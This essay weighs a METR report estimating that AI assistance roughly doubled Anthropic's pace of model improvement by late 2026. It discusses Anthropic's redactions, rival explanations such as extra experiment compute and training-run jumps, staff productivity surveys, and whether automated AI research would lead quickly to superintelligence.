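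People who doubt that chips are a serious bottleneck have some good replies. Better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. A researcher with excellent judgment needs fewer experiments, and can learn a lot from small ones. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them at large scale. OpenAI's staff also seem to value chips highly, because to keep their AI they would give up a larger share of their team than of its computing power.

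METR searched Anthropic's data for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that a shortage of data, new ideas, or chips for experiments or training would stop progress in the next twelve months. It wasn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public report, so outsiders can't use the report to settle the argument.

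### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, records of how much code people wrote, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

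The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate relies partly on three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, other tests and some models left out, and nearly every version gave about twice the old rate.

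METR's overall judgment, based on all the evidence, including what it couldn't publish, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, adds that most of the METR staff on the project hold this view and that they still disagree among themselves.

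METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power for training didn't cause the speedup. According to Infobae, METR's best guess is that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October. With a speedup of 1.9, Anthropic would therefore have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the speedup began in late 2025.

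So far AI has helped mainly as an assistant. One researcher told METR that people at Anthropic had found very promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, but it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. So Anthropic doesn't yet have the fully automated research that the formula assumes.

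The full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic and METR agreed that Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and that METR could say whether its conclusions depended on what was removed. According to the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence and most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment much more than is ideal.

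Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the day the report came out. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were cut because they were commercially sensitive and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons are plausible, but either would lead to the same cuts, so we can't tell which mattered more.

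Anthropic had also set a threshold, which it would reach when AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then it plans to have stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development. In August, its public risk report said the speedup was "less than a factor of 2". METR, which also saw a private version, said the public one understated the speedup. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers.

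80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its share sale, that it has crossed the threshold. This supports METR's estimate because Anthropic had a reason not to say so, as the admission puts pressure on it to take expensive precautions. However, the admission may also please investors.

### Other explanations for the speedup

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the test scores are consistent with a smaller speedup. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-time jump. Allowing for that jump, he estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The jump to Mythos was large, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from index scores that the length of tasks Anthropic's models could handle doubled almost three times in the two months after Opus 4.6.

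Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the test scores, which were the only part Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the higher figure more seriously. This is a fair reply if you trust METR's judgment, but skeptics can't check that evidence.

Progress in AI has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in 2024 that seems to coincide with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new training method can speed up progress once, and the next method may not arrive for years. METR acknowledges that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also lists reasons its estimate could be too low, including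 signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

Tadepalli had at first largely confirmed METR's findings in an explainer, but by 22 November he had become less comfortable with that position. He notes that METR ruled out computing power for training as the cause but not computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even with no extra help from AI. He thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips to work with. Anthropic could probably afford it. Its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

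This objection is good, but it can't explain the whole speedup that METR estimates. If extra chips account for a factor of 1.24, something else has to contribute a factor of about 1.5 to reach 1.9, which is nearly as much as the model predicts for researchers who are seven times as fast. If AI makes researchers only 1.3 times as fast, AI and chips together give a factor of about 1.4, the same as Ord's figure. So Tadepalli's explanation is most plausible if METR has also overestimated the speedup. And if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is partly responsible for the chips' effect too.

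He also points to Google DeepMind, which he had considered out of the race six months earlier. SemiAnalysis had also said it was no longer a leading laboratory. Since then, its new Gemini models have done very well on tests, even though its figures for automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If better internal AI were what mattered most, DeepMind should have fallen further behind.

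I think this is evidence against one company pulling permanently ahead, but only weak evidence against AI speeding up research. DeepMind's researchers use AI too, and copying a rival's ideas is easier than having them first. We also can't tell from the public models how far ahead Anthropic's unreleased ones are, as Tadepalli recognizes.

### How much faster researchers work

In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, employees used emoji to say how much the latest model sped up their work. By October the figure had reached 12 times, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Tadepalli thinks this is far too high. He suspects asking for a multiple encourages large answers, since few people would say they had become 1,100% more productive.

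METR agrees that the polls are very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a company doesn't become twelve times faster just because each employee does. Discrediting the polls therefore hardly affects METR's own estimate. It does more to weaken the explainers by Tadepalli and Ajeya Cotra, which used the polls to show that AI's help could account for the whole acceleration.

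Tadepalli prefers OpenAI's survey of its research staff, which asked what they would give up to keep their AI. He calculates from their answers that it makes them only about 1.3 times as fast. But he says the survey compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, an older one, whereas Anthropic's staff compared AI with no AI, so the 1.3 leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. The figure is still relevant to why progress sped up over the past year, because that depends on how much more AI helps now than it did before.

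Other estimates fall between these two. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold, though the company thought the true figure was a bit lower, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies researchers became more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He adds that others at METR disagree.

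Surveys can be badly wrong. In May, METR (2026) criticized one of Anthropic's staff surveys for its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and said the results were of little use for judging the risk. In METR's own survey, 349 technical workers reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, but METR's *Featured Research* says there are reasons to doubt that the gain was so large. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos announcement, estimates that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

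Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes the best-known warning, a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Afterwards they thought AI had cut the time they needed by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. The tools are far better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial still shows that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all.

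These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's 80%. In Greenblatt's model, researchers would have to work at least seven times as fast for AI alone to speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and that is far more than any of the more careful estimates suggests. Most of those estimates predate the autumn's models, which may explain part of the difference. Greenblatt's model may also underestimate AI's effect, for example if AI helps researchers choose better experiments as well as work faster. Or METR may have given AI too much of the credit. The evidence that Anthropic removed might show which is right.

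### From AI research to superintelligence

Tadepalli's most important objection would stand even if METR were right about everything. METR measured how fast AI is getting better at well-specified tasks and how much AI contributed to that progress, but it didn't test whether an AI that can do all of AI research would soon surpass people at everything else. The AI Futures Project treats that step as more of the same research, but many people who expect superintelligence to arrive late think progress will slow down there.

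They argue that other fields need data that nobody can collect quickly. Someone testing a medicine has to wait for the patients to get better or worse, and a million excellent AI researchers couldn't shorten that wait. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible, though he says he hasn't thought about it enough to join the debate.

The main reply, from Kokotajlo, is that automated researchers would soon overcome AI's need for huge amounts of data. A lawyer becomes competent without reading millions of contracts, which shows that learning from less data is possible. This ability would help most in fields where data exist but are scarce, and less where the only way to check an answer is to wait.

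Some evidence suggests that AI's progress is broad. METR compared nine sets of tests in areas that included science, mathematics, robotics, computer use and driving. The length of the tasks AI could do grew at generally similar rates, close to the seven-month doubling METR had first found for software. But all of these tests could be scored, so they are weak evidence about work where good answers are hard to recognize. Epoch AI likewise warns that AI's progress on such work may not have sped up as much in 2024.

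Test scores can also miss progress. METR points out that AI's scores in mathematics haven't accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. If something similar is happening in other fields, superintelligence may be closer than it appears from test scores. Mathematics is a favorable case for AI, though, because proofs are easy to check.

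How much METR's report should change when someone expects superintelligence depends mostly on how likely they think it is to follow soon after AI research is automated. Suppose two people read the report and both raise their estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from 30% to 60%. The first thinks there is an 80% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years, so her estimated chance of it arriving this way by the end of 2030 rises from at least 24% to at least 48%. The second thinks there is only a 10% chance that it would follow that quickly, so his estimate rises from at least 3% to at least 6%. Another report of the same kind from Anthropic wouldn't bring their estimates much closer. They would learn more from seeing whether an AI that had mastered AI research could quickly become excellent at a job where feedback is slow.
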